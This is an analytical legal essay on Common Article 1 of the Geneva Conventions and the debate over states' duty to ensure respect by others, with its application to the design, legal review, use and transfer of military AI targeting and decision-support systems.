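# Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and state duties over military AI

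## What does Common Article 1 say, and how does the ICRC read it?

Common Article 1 opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. In it, the "High Contracting Parties" (the states that have joined) "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Every state has joined the Conventions. They are a central part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how states and armed groups fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting.

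Nobody disputes that these words bind a state to keep its own forces within the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation in Geneva that drafted the article, holds that a state must also do something about violations by other states and armed groups. The United States and some scholars disagree. This matters for military AI because one state may build a targeting system, a second may supply the data and a third may fire the weapon.

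The ICRC sets out its reading in commentaries that explain the Conventions article by article. The commentaries do not bind states, though lawyers consult them constantly. The ICRC lawyer Jean Pictet edited the first set in the 1950s. *Common Article 1 and the Duty to “Ensure Respect”* (Schmitt and Watts, 2020) points out that the forewords to that set describe each volume as the personal work of its authors and leave official interpretation to the states.

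### The words of the article

To "respect" the Conventions is to obey them. States must keep their treaties anyway, and the ICRC concedes in paragraph 177 of its 2020 Commentary that on this point the article adds nothing to general international law. The Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* agrees. A state breaks this undertaking, like any other, when conduct breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct counts in law as the state's own. The acts of soldiers and officials are attributable to the state because they are its organs. So are the acts of armed groups under its effective control and, in some cases, of private military companies it hires. The acts of a firm that merely sells software to the army ordinarily are not.

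If an army attacks with the help of an autonomous weapon system or an AI decision-support system, the attack is attributable to the state. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. When lawyers assess whether an attack made with a decision-support system was a breach, they can examine a human decision about a particular target. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be the one to activate it, which someone can take before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit.

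The phrase "ensure respect" was new in 1949. The ICRC had put it into the draft it submitted to a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in 1948. According to the ICRC's *一九四九年《日内瓦公约》新版评注*, the Chinese edition of its 2016 Commentary, the drafters explained that states, besides applying the Conventions themselves, had to do all they could to see the underlying humanitarian principles applied universally. The diplomatic conference of 1949 adopted the phrase after little debate. In the ICRC's analysis, to ensure something is to make certain that it happens, so states must act before any violation occurs, starting in peacetime. The Conventions spell out some of the steps, such as teaching the rules to the armed forces and passing criminal laws against grave breaches. The ICRC regards others as implied, including issuing orders, supervising how subordinates carry them out and providing legal advisers.

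The phrase "in all circumstances" already appeared in the Conventions of 1929. Schmitt and Watts give it two meanings: a state must obey the Conventions even when its enemy does not, and whether or not it had good reason to go to war. The ICRC accepts both meanings and also applies the phrase to peacetime and to civil wars. It concludes that a state can hardly ever excuse a violation with the general defences of international law, such as self-defence or necessity. Schmitt and Watts reply that the phrase does not extend the duty beyond wars between states, or to states that are not fighting. Whether the duty applies in peacetime matters for AI because armies do much of their designing, testing and buying then.

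### The internal and the external duty

The ICRC divides "ensure respect" into an internal and an external duty. The internal duty covers a state's armed forces, anyone else whose acts are attributable to the state, and the rest of the population under its authority, including private persons in territory it occupies. The state must take reasonable care to prevent and punish violations by private persons, but it is not responsible for everything they do. On this reading, a technology company and its engineers fall within the internal duty of the state where they work, even though their conduct is not attributable to that state.

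The external duty concerns the parties to a conflict, and every other state owes it, whether neutral, allied or hostile to the party concerned. It gives states a negative obligation not to encourage, aid or assist in violations, and a positive obligation to do everything reasonably in their power to prevent and end them.

Two paragraphs of the 2016 Commentary bear most directly on military cooperation, and both concern the negative obligation. Under paragraph 161, a state in a coalition must stay out of any particular operation in which it expects breaches of the Conventions, if that expectation rests on "facts or knowledge of past patterns". Paragraph 162 applies the same test to arms. A state must not transfer weapons if facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient will use them to violate the Conventions, and a footnote adds that it must therefore make a proper assessment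 before any transfer. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, the head of the ICRC's project to update the commentaries, quotes paragraph 161 in full and traces the test to the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice asked whether violations were "likely or foreseeable". He advises legal advisers to err on the side of caution when in doubt.

The positive obligation leaves states more room to choose their own measures, provided these are adequate. Paragraph 181 of the 2016 Commentary lists the possibilities. A state can raise a violation in confidence or condemn it in public. It can make an ally's compliance a condition of joint operations, or plan those operations with the ally to prevent violations. It can limit or refuse arms transfers, impose sanctions or take the case to the United Nations. Nothing on the list entitles a state to use force that the UN Charter would otherwise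 forbid.

How much a state must do depends on due diligence, a standard that judges it by the reasonable efforts it made and not by whether it succeeded. A state that did everything reasonable has complied even if the violations continue. Four considerations set the level of effort:

- the means reasonably available to the state
- its influence over those responsible
- the gravity of the breach
- what the state knew or could foresee

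The ICRC takes much of this from the International Court's 2007 judgment on the duty to prevent genocide. The Court assessed a state's capacity to influence events partly by its distance from them and the strength of its political and other links with the main actors.

A distant state with no ties to the warring parties may therefore satisfy the duty with a protest, while an ally has to do more. The ICRC describes the duty as particularly strong for a partner in joint operations. It considers a state uniquely placed to influence another's forces if it finances, equips, arms or trains them, or plans operations with them and reviews those operations afterwards. The same reasoning would apply to a state that maintains an ally's targeting software and can see the targets the software proposes, since that state has both the knowledge and the means to intervene.

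The standard is still loose. Just Security's *Geneva Convention III Commentary* (2020) contrasts it with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which a state must act to protect a person's life once it knows, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk". The ICRC names the relevant factors but gives no comparable threshold for the external duty, so a government cannot work out from them how many bad strikes by an ally should trigger a response.

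### From the first commentaries to those of 2016, 2020 and 2025

Pictet's team was far more cautious. Most of what the 1952 volume contains on "ensure respect" concerns a state's own conduct. The state must supervise how its officials carry out orders, not just issue them and let officials act as they please. The team wrote little about other states. In the English edition, it wrote that if one state fails in its obligations, the others "may, and should, endeavor" to bring it back to respect for the Convention. Schmitt and Watts read this as encouragement only, since the team used the language of obligation when it meant an obligation.

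The ICRC says in a 2016 footnote that the verb in the French original of the 1952 commentary means "must". Henckaerts likewise quotes the commentary as saying that other states "must endeavor" to act, though the English edition is worded differently. Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, argues for an external duty but still calls the early volumes "more equivocal" than the new ones. That description seems fair, since the French and English versions differ.

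The ICRC dropped the caution in its 2016 Commentary on the First Convention. It presented the external duty as the prevailing view, explained the duty's two parts at length, and repeated the position in its 2017 Commentary on the Second Convention. Several governments then objected. In paragraph 202 of its 2020 Commentary on the Third Convention, the ICRC wrote that "[t]here is disagreement as to the legal nature of the positive component". Robson, a legal counsellor at the British mission in Geneva, wrote in *Ensuring Respect for the Geneva Conventions* (2020) that he welcomed the ICRC "finally" acknowledging this.

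The change is smaller than that suggests. The 2016 text already recorded that some people questioned the legal nature of the positive obligation because its content is undefined and largely left to the states. The 2020 Commentary gives the same reason but describes a disagreement rather than the doubts of "some". The ICRC still concludes, in paragraph 205, that open wording is no ground for denying that the obligation exists. It also kept the passage on coalition operations, as paragraph 194. The ICRC acknowledges disagreement only about the positive obligation, not about the duty not to encourage or assist violations.

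The last volume, on the Fourth Convention and the protection of civilians, appeared in October 2025 after five years of research and consultations (Henckaerts 2025, *Protecting civilians in good faith*, introduction). It keeps the internal and external duties (paragraph 189) and the due diligence standard (paragraph 241). EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* highlights paragraphs 224 to 228, on contributing to violations through acts or omissions, especially the last two, which it connects with a duty to assess the risks before providing weapons, training or intelligence. On this account, a state that sends an ally target data for an AI system must first consider what the ally is likely to do with the data, even if the state never ships a weapon.

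### How the negative obligation differs from Article 16

General international law has its own rule on complicity. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (a UN body of legal experts) completed in 2001, a state is responsible if it knowingly aids or assists another state in committing a wrongful act. States that reject the external duty accept this responsibility, so how much the ICRC's reading adds depends on how far the two rules differ.

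They differ first over the state of mind required. The text of Article 16 refers to "knowledge of the circumstances", but the Commission's commentary also requires that the assisting state intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. The ICRC requires no such intent for Common Article 1. Paragraph 193 of its 2020 Commentary gives the example of a state that provides money or material knowing that the recipient will use it to commit violations. That state breaches Common Article 1, even if it is not complicit under Article 16.

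Hill-Cawthorne (2021), in *GCIII Commentary*, doubts that this gap is wide, because a court could infer intent from certain or nearly certain knowledge. Hill-Cawthorne is probably right about the example in paragraph 193. But the ICRC's paragraphs on coalitions and arms require only an expectation based on facts or past patterns, not near-certainty. If a state supplies a decision-support system to an ally whose forces have already carried out several unlawful attacks with an earlier version, the supplier may hope for better conduct this time and cannot be nearly certain that more unlawful attacks will follow. Article 16 would probably not cover that supply, but paragraph 162 could.

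The required link to the violation differs as well. Article 16 covers positive help that contributes materially to the wrongful act, and the Commission deliberately excluded mere encouragement. The ICRC's rule forbids encouragement too. For assistance, its test is whether the recipient will use the support to commit violations, with no minimum contribution. On the usual view, Article 16 applies only where one state helps another, while the ICRC's rule also covers help to armed groups. Article 16 generally does not cover failures to act, but the positive obligation under Common Article 1 can make them unlawful.

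It is less clear whether the violation must actually have happened. Responsibility for complicity under Article 16 derives from another state's wrongful act, so it cannot arise without one. Under the ICRC's test, a state must withhold the weapon, or leave the operation, as soon as it expects violations. Yet the ICRC's reason for leaving the operation is that taking part would amount to assisting violations, which seems to presuppose that some occur. The 2016 Commentary does not settle what follows if a state makes a forbidden transfer and the recipient then behaves lawfully. Hill-Cawthorne argues that a state that encourages violations should be in breach even if none occur, much as a person can be guilty of inciting a crime that nobody commits.

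### Which rules the duty covers

The article has a further limit that matters for AI targeting. States promise to ensure respect for "the present Convention", and the four Conventions mainly protect people who are wounded, captured or under an enemy's control, along with hospitals and medical staff. Most of the written rules on choosing and attacking targets came later, in Additional Protocol I of 1977. They include the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause excessive civilian harm and must take precautions. These are the rules a faulty targeting system is most likely to lead an army to break.

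The Protocol has its own Article 1(1), which repeats the undertaking with "this Protocol" in place of "the present Convention". Parties therefore have a treaty duty to ensure respect for the Protocol's targeting rules. The United States and Israel are not parties, so for them Common Article 1, read by itself, covers an AI-assisted strike on a protected hospital but not most questions about how an army selects its targets.

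The ICRC closes this gap with customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Rule 139 of its study of customary IHL requires each party to a conflict to respect IHL as a whole and to ensure that its own forces do so. Under Rule 144, which contains the external duty, states may not encourage violations of IHL by the parties to a conflict and must "exert their influence, to the degree possible, to stop violations".

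Rule 144 is worded more narrowly than the duty the ICRC finds in the treaty. It does not expressly ban aiding or assisting violations, and it refers to stopping violations but not to preventing them. The ICRC writes in its 2016 Commentary that the customary duty has the same meaning as the treaty duty, which would add both elements. Anyone who rejects the ICRC's reading of the treaty has little reason to accept this, and Schmitt and Watts deny that state practice supports any external duty. So where the United States or Israel uses AI to select targets, or helps another state do so, the broad duty has to rest largely on custom.

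## Does the duty cover what other states do?

Both sides accept the rules for interpreting treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which even states outside that convention, such as the United States, follow. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider the parties' later practice if it "establishes the agreement of the parties" on the meaning. Under Article 32, they may use the drafting record to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if it is still unclear. The sides disagree over what the 1949 drafting record proves, and over whether the parties can count as agreeing when a few of them object.

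### The case against an external duty

Schmitt and Watts argue that delegates to the 1949 diplomatic conference added "ensure respect" only to extend the duty to each state's whole population, and Norway, the United States and France described the purpose that way. They also rely on the scholar Frits Kalshoven, who studied the record at length in 1999 and concluded that a state has a legal duty to make its own forces and population respect the Conventions, but only a moral duty to try to influence other states.

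Schmitt and Watts also note that when the Conventions' other articles require a state to act on the conduct of others, they usually do so expressly. A state that hands prisoners of war to another state must monitor how they are treated there. Every state must search for people suspected of grave breaches and prosecute or extradite them. The delegates also discussed a procedure for inquiring into alleged violations and agreed that only the warring states could start it. Additional Protocol I follows the same pattern, with separate articles on meetings of the parties, joint action with the United Nations and a fact-finding commission. Schmitt and Watts infer that if states had meant to accept a burden as heavy as the external duty, they would have written it down.

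Their third argument is about what states have done since. Almost any government can condemn a violation in public, yet most stay silent. If silence breached Common Article 1, most states would be in breach during most international wars, but governments do not treat one another as violators for staying silent. Those that do speak out often do nothing more. In 2015 the United States accused Russia of serious violations in Ukraine but still imported more than $16 billion of Russian goods. Several governments kept arming Saudi Arabia despite repeated findings of violations in Yemen. Schmitt and Watts concede that this example is not directly on point, because the war in Yemen was legally non-international. They give little weight to votes for UN resolutions, because states often cast them for political reasons.

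The open refusals are the strongest part of this case, because Article 31 requires agreement, which is hard to find when several military powers say no. Silence is weaker evidence, since a distant state can meet the duty by protesting in private.

The argument from 1949 is the weakest. Schmitt and Watts write of a "well established and agreed original meaning", but the ICRC's delegate answered the narrow reading at the conference by repeating the broader aim the ICRC had given for the phrase in 1948. Schmitt and Watts both hold posts at the Lieber Institute at West Point. Yet the institute's *Respect for the Convention*, a guide sharply critical of the ICRC, suggests it may be best to regard the drafting record as inconclusive.

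### The reply

Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the Method of Treaty Interpretation*, concedes that the wording alone does not settle the question, because "ensure respect" can reasonably mean respect by a state's own people or by others too. Some supporters of the external duty point to human rights treaties, where similar wording obliges states to protect people against third parties. Hill-Cawthorne finds the comparison weak because those duties often cover only people within the state's jurisdiction. An external duty would serve the Conventions' humanitarian purpose, but that does not prove that the duty exists.

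In 1949 Italy's delegate complained that the phrase "ensure respect" was either redundant or a new concept in international law, and asked for a clearer definition. The conference never agreed on one. Hill-Cawthorne concludes that there was no settled narrow meaning for later practice to overturn. This matters because Schmitt and Watts demand strong evidence for the external duty, which they treat as a change to the treaty.

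The argument from the other articles also loses some force. The meetings under Article 7 of the Protocol deal with general problems of application, not particular violations. Negotiators included Article 89, on joint action with the United Nations, to confirm that states responding to violations must keep within the UN Charter. Specific procedures like these can exist alongside a general duty, though that is not itself a reason to accept the external duty.

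Hill-Cawthorne cites later practice as a positive reason to read the duty as covering what other states do. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted by 141 to 7, with 21 abstentions, for a resolution that invoked Article 1 and called on all parties to the Fourth Convention to make every effort to ensure Israel's respect for it. In 1997 it had recommended, by 139 votes to 3, that states take measures to that end "in fulfilment of their obligations under article 1". Five Nordic states jointly invoked the duty in the Security Council in January 2022, and the European Union included it in guidance for its members on arms exports.

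This practice is broad, but most of it concerns one occupation, and most of it supports a duty to respond to violations already under way. Hill-Cawthorne accepts that states less often mention the duties to prevent violations and not to assist them, but reasons that a state obliged to try to end violations can hardly be free to assist them. Hill-Cawthorne also counts abstentions as support where the abstaining state has not otherwise objected, which seems generous.

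The objecting states matter because, on the usual view, later practice counts under Article 31 only if all the parties agree. The International Law Commission places practice without that agreement under Article 32, where it carries less weight. Hill-Cawthorne replies that courts have not been so strict. In Loizidou v. Turkey (1995), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the practice of other member states against Turkey, even though Turkey had consistently done the opposite. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, partly because most states in the region allowed the procedure. Hill-Cawthorne concludes that dissent reduces the weight of majority practice but does not exclude it.

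This is the most contestable step in the reply. Both cases come from human rights courts, which may read their treaties more freely than a court settling disputes between states would. Hill-Cawthorne finds the same approach in some opinions of the International Court of Justice. But in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, that Court refused to treat resolutions adopted without Japan's support as establishing the parties' agreement. A treaty article has one meaning for all its parties, so if a large majority can fix that meaning, the external duty binds the United States despite its objections. If agreement has to be unanimous, this practice cannot fix the meaning for any party.

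Hill-Cawthorne's last argument comes from the drafting of Additional Protocol I. Schmitt and Watts find no sign that the negotiators meant its Article 1(1) to create an external duty. Hill-Cawthorne looks beyond the debate on that article to a questionnaire the ICRC sent governments in 1973 on how to improve compliance with the Conventions. By Hill-Cawthorne's reading, Belgium, Canada, Israel, Malaysia, South Korea, West Germany and the United States treated the external duty as a legal obligation in their replies, as did Britain, less clearly. Argentina, Australia, Denmark and Yugoslavia leaned against that view. At the conference itself, Pakistan's delegate said that other parties "were bound to endeavour" to bring a violator back to respect for the law, and nobody seems to have objected.

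These records make it hard to call the external duty a recent invention, but they are weaker evidence of what the conference agreed. An unchallenged remark in a debate on another article is only slight evidence of agreement. Robson, the British government lawyer, has also questioned the ICRC's account of the questionnaire replies. Robin Geiss, who supports the external duty, has called the drafting history of the Protocols "rather inconclusive".

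The two sides also disagree about whether the duty applies in civil wars, where much of today's fighting takes place. Schmitt and Watts point out that Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on such wars, contains no undertaking to ensure respect. Hill-Cawthorne answers that negotiators cut that treaty heavily at the last moment, so the missing clause means little. But Hill-Cawthorne finds much less state practice concerning civil wars and claims only that the duty arguably applies to them.

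### Which states reject the duty

Brian Egan, then Legal Adviser to the US State Department, gave the clearest rejection of the external duty in a speech in April 2016, saying "we do not share this expansive interpretation of Common Article 1". He said the United States would, as a matter of policy, encourage its partners to obey the law. To judge whether its help to them was lawful, it would look to the general law of state responsibility and to the partners' own compliance. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, repeated the rejection in May 2019 at a conference held by the Israeli military.

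The International Law Commission then drew other governments into the dispute through its work on protecting the environment in armed conflict. In a draft commentary, it noted that Common Article 1 "is also interpreted" to require states to use their influence to prevent and stop violations, and acknowledged the disagreement in footnotes. In comments that the UN published in January 2022, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected that interpretation, while Switzerland supported it. In the General Assembly's legal committee that October, Canada opposed it and Palestine supported it.

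The objectors have not been consistent, as Hill-Cawthorne's survey of their records shows:

| State | Rejected the external duty | Acted inconsistently with that position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016, 2019 and 2022 | Accepted the duty in its 1973 reply; in 1990 voted for a Security Council resolution calling on states to ensure Israel's respect "in accordance with article 1" |
| Canada | 2017, in its own Federal Court, and 2022 | Accepted the duty in its 1973 reply; voted for the same 1990 resolution |
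| Israel | 1999, in narrower terms, and 2022 | Accepted the duty in its 1973 reply |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Often votes for General Assembly resolutions that invoke Article 1 |
| Australia | 1973; in 2016 a senior government lawyer rejected the positive obligations | Voted for some earlier resolutions that invoke Article 1 |

Schmitt and Watts would not accept the votes as evidence of a legal view, and Egan's speech shows that the United States did not see its 1990 vote as a commitment. But the 1973 replies are harder for them to dismiss, because the ICRC had asked those governments specifically about compliance with the Conventions.

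The objectors are a small minority, as Hill-Cawthorne says, but they include states that often fight in coalitions and supply other armies. Schmitt and Watts argue that for customary law the American objection carries more weight than a typical state's, because the United States fights so often and has so much influence over its partners.

### What the International Court of Justice has held

In *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), its order in Nicaragua v. Germany, the International Court of Justice relied on two of its earlier rulings about the duty. The first was its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had funded, trained and equipped the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the Central Intelligence Agency had distributed a manual with advice on assassinating certain civilians. The Court held that the United States had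 a duty not to encourage the rebels to violate the Conventions.

Schmitt and Watts accept that result but derive it from other rules, such as the duty to carry out treaties in good faith. Their derivation is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the obligation "does not derive only from the Conventions themselves", which implies that it derives partly from them. The judgment is therefore good authority for a ban on encouraging violations. The Court did not have to decide whether a state must also take steps to stop violations by others.

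The Court went further in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. It wrote that every party to the Conventions, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict", must ensure compliance with them. The Court included the duty to ensure Israel's compliance in its formal answer to the General Assembly, not only in its reasoning. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court gave almost no reasons for the finding. Judge Kooijmans refused to support it because of this lack of reasoning, and he could not see what action the duty might require of individual states beyond diplomatic protests. The Court restated the obligation in July 2024, in the reasoning of its advisory opinion on Israel's policies and practices in the occupied territory.

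In Nicaragua v. Germany, Nicaragua invoked the duty against arms exports. It asked the International Court of Justice for an urgent order suspending German military aid to Israel, and the Court refused by fifteen votes to one. Germany had told the Court that the value of newly licensed exports had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Despite refusing the order, the Court quoted its 2004 opinion and reminded "all States" of their obligations on arms transfers to parties to a conflict, "in order to avoid the risk" that the recipients use the arms to violate the Conventions. The refusal did not depend on that reminder, and the Court expressly left the merits open, so its remarks indicate how the judges see the law but are not a ruling on what Common Article 1 requires of an exporter.

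Germany's own argument may be the more useful evidence, because Germany is a large arms exporter and was defending its exports. It denied that Common Article 1 forbids all military support to a state at war, but accepted that a supplier must first properly assess the risk of violations. The *Declaration of Judge Cleveland*, attached to the order, records that both governments accepted a positive obligation to prevent violations by other states, which goes beyond the general rule against aiding or assisting those violations. Neither side therefore argued before the Court that the external duty does not exist.

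### The F-35 cases

Campaigners have tested the duty most directly in lawsuits over parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Israel has used in Gaza. Eight partner countries build it and send spare parts to a shared pool that Israel, as a customer, can draw from. A government that supplies the pool may not know which aircraft will receive a given part.

In the Netherlands, campaigners won on other law. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the government to stop the exports to Israel. As Cleveland recounts the judgment, the court relied on the licensing rules in the Arms Trade Treaty and in the Common Position on arms exports, a binding European Union instrument that requires governments to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods in serious violations of IHL. Campaigners who can rely on an enforceable rule of this kind hardly need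 Common Article 1. The Dutch government had weighed that risk against its relations with allies such as Israel and the United States, which the court took as a sign that the government did not regard the rules as obligatory. The government had also recognised no duty to keep reviewing a standing licence. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court left the assessment to the government, ordered it to reassess the licence within six weeks and kept the ban in place in the meantime.

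The English case raised the article more directly. In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for military exports that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. It exempted F-35 parts unless it could identify them as destined for Israel, because ministers believed a wider suspension would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and damage NATO's defences. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exemption breached Common Article 1, among other treaty provisions, and a matching customary duty that it said formed part of English common law.

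The exemption would be hard to defend on the ICRC's reading. *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law in Arms-Transfer Decisions*, published in Just Security, sets out the ICRC's position that a state must withhold weapons where a clear risk persists, and that security or foreign policy can never override this. The ICRC applies the same rule to parts and components, and criticises joint production arrangements that leave a contributing state unable to object to where the finished weapon goes. A government that rejects the external duty would instead ask whether supplying the parts amounted to knowing assistance under Article 16, which is harder to show when the parts pass through a common pool.

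The English courts did not choose between these positions on the treaty. In June 2025, the judges in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Males and Steyn, refused permission for the claim. English courts generally cannot interpret or apply a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, unless it has a "domestic foothold", meaning that a question of English law depends on it. Al-Haq argued that the government's export criteria provided one because they include a promise to respect Britain's international obligations. It cited earlier cases in which judges had checked official guidance on human trafficking against the treaty that the guidance was meant to implement. Males and Steyn declined to extend that reasoning to national defence. They held that courts must construe a foothold narrowly enough to stay out of decisions that belong to ministers, and that even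 with a foothold, courts have very little room to overrule a minister on such matters. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *An affirmation of orthodox principles*, expects footholds to be difficult to establish in national security cases.

The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal in November 2025. The court's *Press Summary* (2025) explains that two of the three main grounds failed because the minister had not claimed to apply the export criteria when exempting the F-35 parts. By setting the criteria aside for the F-35 programme, the government had also removed the legal basis Al-Haq needed to bring Common Article 1 before an English judge.

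## What does the duty ask of a state that develops, uses or transfers military AI?

Much of what Common Article 1 requires of a state that builds military AI falls under the internal duty, which even Schmitt and Watts accept.

### Design, testing and review

Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, applies this internal duty to every stage of an AI system's life. Many of the choices that determine whether an army can use a system lawfully are made long before any attack, when engineers pick the training data and officials write the contract. Roscini wants states to make developers assess their designs against IHL from the start, with lawyers and engineers working together. Developers should also check for inaccurate data, bias and weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. In a system that recommends targets, for example, developers decide early whether the software warns an operator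 that the intelligence about a building is years old, and whether the operator can click past the warning.

Before an army fields an AI system, it has to test it and carry out a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that "means or method" can include AI that is not itself a weapon, which would extend the review to many decision-support systems.

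Roscini argues that testing and review of an AI system must continue for as long as it is in service, because updates or retraining can change it and it may perform differently when the army moves it from open country to a crowded city. A shell usually needs only one review because it does not change after the army buys it. Roscini does not say how large a change to an AI system must be before the lawyers start again, and a full review each time is unrealistic if a supplier sends updates every few weeks. Due diligence would support a narrower rule, under which the state repeats the tests when a change could alter which targets the system proposes, and repeats the legal review when the tests show that it has.

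Article 36 does not bind the United States or Israel as a treaty rule, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires weapon reviews. Common Article 1 does bind both states, and the ICRC argues that the duty to ensure respect includes taking feasible steps to keep unlawful weapons out of use. Such a duty matters because a government that reviews weapons only under its own regulations can change those regulations whenever it likes.

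As a basis for review, though, Common Article 1 is narrower than Article 36. Reviewers would have to check whether a system can recognise a hospital or an ambulance, but not how it treats ordinary houses. Customary law protects houses, but Rule 139 is addressed to the parties to a conflict, so a state could claim that it owes no review under that rule until it is at war. Waiting until then would be impractical, because an army can hardly begin testing a targeting system once it is relying on it in combat.

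Operators need training in the specific task they use AI for, and Roscini wants manuals and rules of engagement to cover it. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without using one's own judgement. Boutin is more pessimistic and argues that some systems work at such speed and scale that even a well-trained operator cannot properly check the results. If so, the army has to slow the process down or use the system for something else.

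When an attack goes wrong, the state needs an effective procedure for investigating it and laws that make clear who is liable. Roscini also sees these measures as a way to prevent further violations.

States can regulate technology companies through legislation and can also set terms as their customers. Roscini proposes contracts that require a supplier to show that its system has passed testing and legal review, explain the system's limits to its users, and keep monitoring it after delivery. An army can enforce such terms by refusing to pay. Roscini derives these measures from a general standard, however, so a state could accept the internal duty but fulfill it by other means.

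### Who is responsible when AI contributes to a violation?

On the simpler view of attribution, whatever soldiers do with AI in their official capacity is the state's conduct, just as it would be without AI. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane applies this view to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies.

Boutin finds this argument too quick. The law of state responsibility deals only with human conduct, so Boutin asks which human act or omission contributed to the violation. An operator who formally supervises a system but cannot influence the outcome may have contributed nothing. Boutin then looks further up the chain of command. If an air-defence system fires automatically, the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set the limits within which it fires. For a decision-support system, the relevant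 conduct is the operator's if the operator really weighed the recommendation. Otherwise, it is the decision to adopt the system. Boutin concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. Boutin considers treating the machine itself as an agent of the state only for imagined future systems beyond human control, and dislikes the idea because it suggests that machines have moral agency.

Both views lead to the same result for the systems armies use today, but the simpler one seems the better statement of the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that state responsibility, unlike many domestic liability rules, does not rest on causation, and that the commander who authorises the weapon is an organ of the state. Boutin's approach is more useful for finding out what went wrong, because an investigator who follows it will look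 beyond the soldier operating the system to the official who bought it without checking its reliability.

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses the system, because developing or buying AI is itself an act of the state and can breach an international obligation even if nobody comes to harm. If a state learns that its system cannot comply with IHL, it must stop the work or redesign the system with enough human involvement. A buyer must question the supplier and test the product, and cannot use secrecy or ignorance as an excuse.

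The idea that a state can breach its duty before any harm occurs is easier to accept for Article 36 than for Common Article 1. Article 36 requires a specific act, so a state that skips the review has already breached it. Common Article 1's duty to prevent violations is open-ended and may work differently. In its 2007 genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. By the same logic, a state that tests its targeting software badly might not breach Common Article 1 until an unlawful attack follows.

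It is harder to attribute a violation to a state when an armed group committed it using AI that the state supplied. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have had effective control over the group's operations, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, such as a role in organising or planning them. Zigane prefers the looser test because opaque algorithms make it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation, but the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. A claimant would probably have a better chance arguing that the state broke its own obligation not to assist violations than that the group's attacks were the state's acts.

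### What limits apply to transfers?

Roscini counts technical expertise, operational data and intelligence as transfers, along with AI systems themselves. Roscini also places exports by technology companies under the internal duty, which would bind even states that reject the external duty. This is doubtful, because the foreign army commits the violation and the company only supplies the army. But the ICRC notes in Just Security that people in a business can be criminally liable under international law for providing weapons to a party that uses them to commit war crimes. The home state's duty to keep its own population within the law could plausibly require it to stop sales that could create such liability, though not every risky export.

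The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has more exact rules. Under Article 6, a state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time of authorisation that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of IHL or human rights law, and whether safeguards could reduce the risk. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

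These rules cover eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and any parts and components exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble the arms. The treaty does not mention software, but Boutin writes that it "arguably" applies to AI that armies can use in weapon systems. This argument is strongest for guidance software delivered as part of a missile. A program that runs in a headquarters and recommends targets to any unit is hard to describe as a component of a listed weapon, and a data feed is harder still. The European Union's arms export rules go further because the EU's common military list includes a category for software. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty.

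### One transfer, step by step

Suppose state A, a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, licenses target-recommendation software to state B, which is at war with a neighbour. B's officers formally approve every target, and A supplies updates each month. A year later, A receives credible reports that B has used the software in unlawful strikes.

| Stage | ICRC's reading of Common Article 1 | Article 16 alone | Arms Trade Treaty, if it covers the software |
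|---|---|---|---|
| A grants the licence | Assess the risk; refuse if a clear risk remains despite safeguards | No separate duty to assess; do not knowingly assist a wrongful act | Assess the risk; refuse if it is overriding, or if A knows B would commit the listed crimes |
| A supplies updates | Monitor B's use and keep the licence under review | Nothing more unless A learns of violations | Assess again if an update needs a new authorisation |
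| A receives the reports | Investigate, press B to stop and suspend support if a clear risk remains | Stop assistance that meets the tests of knowledge and intent | Treaty encourages A to reassess the licence; rules on new authorisations still apply |

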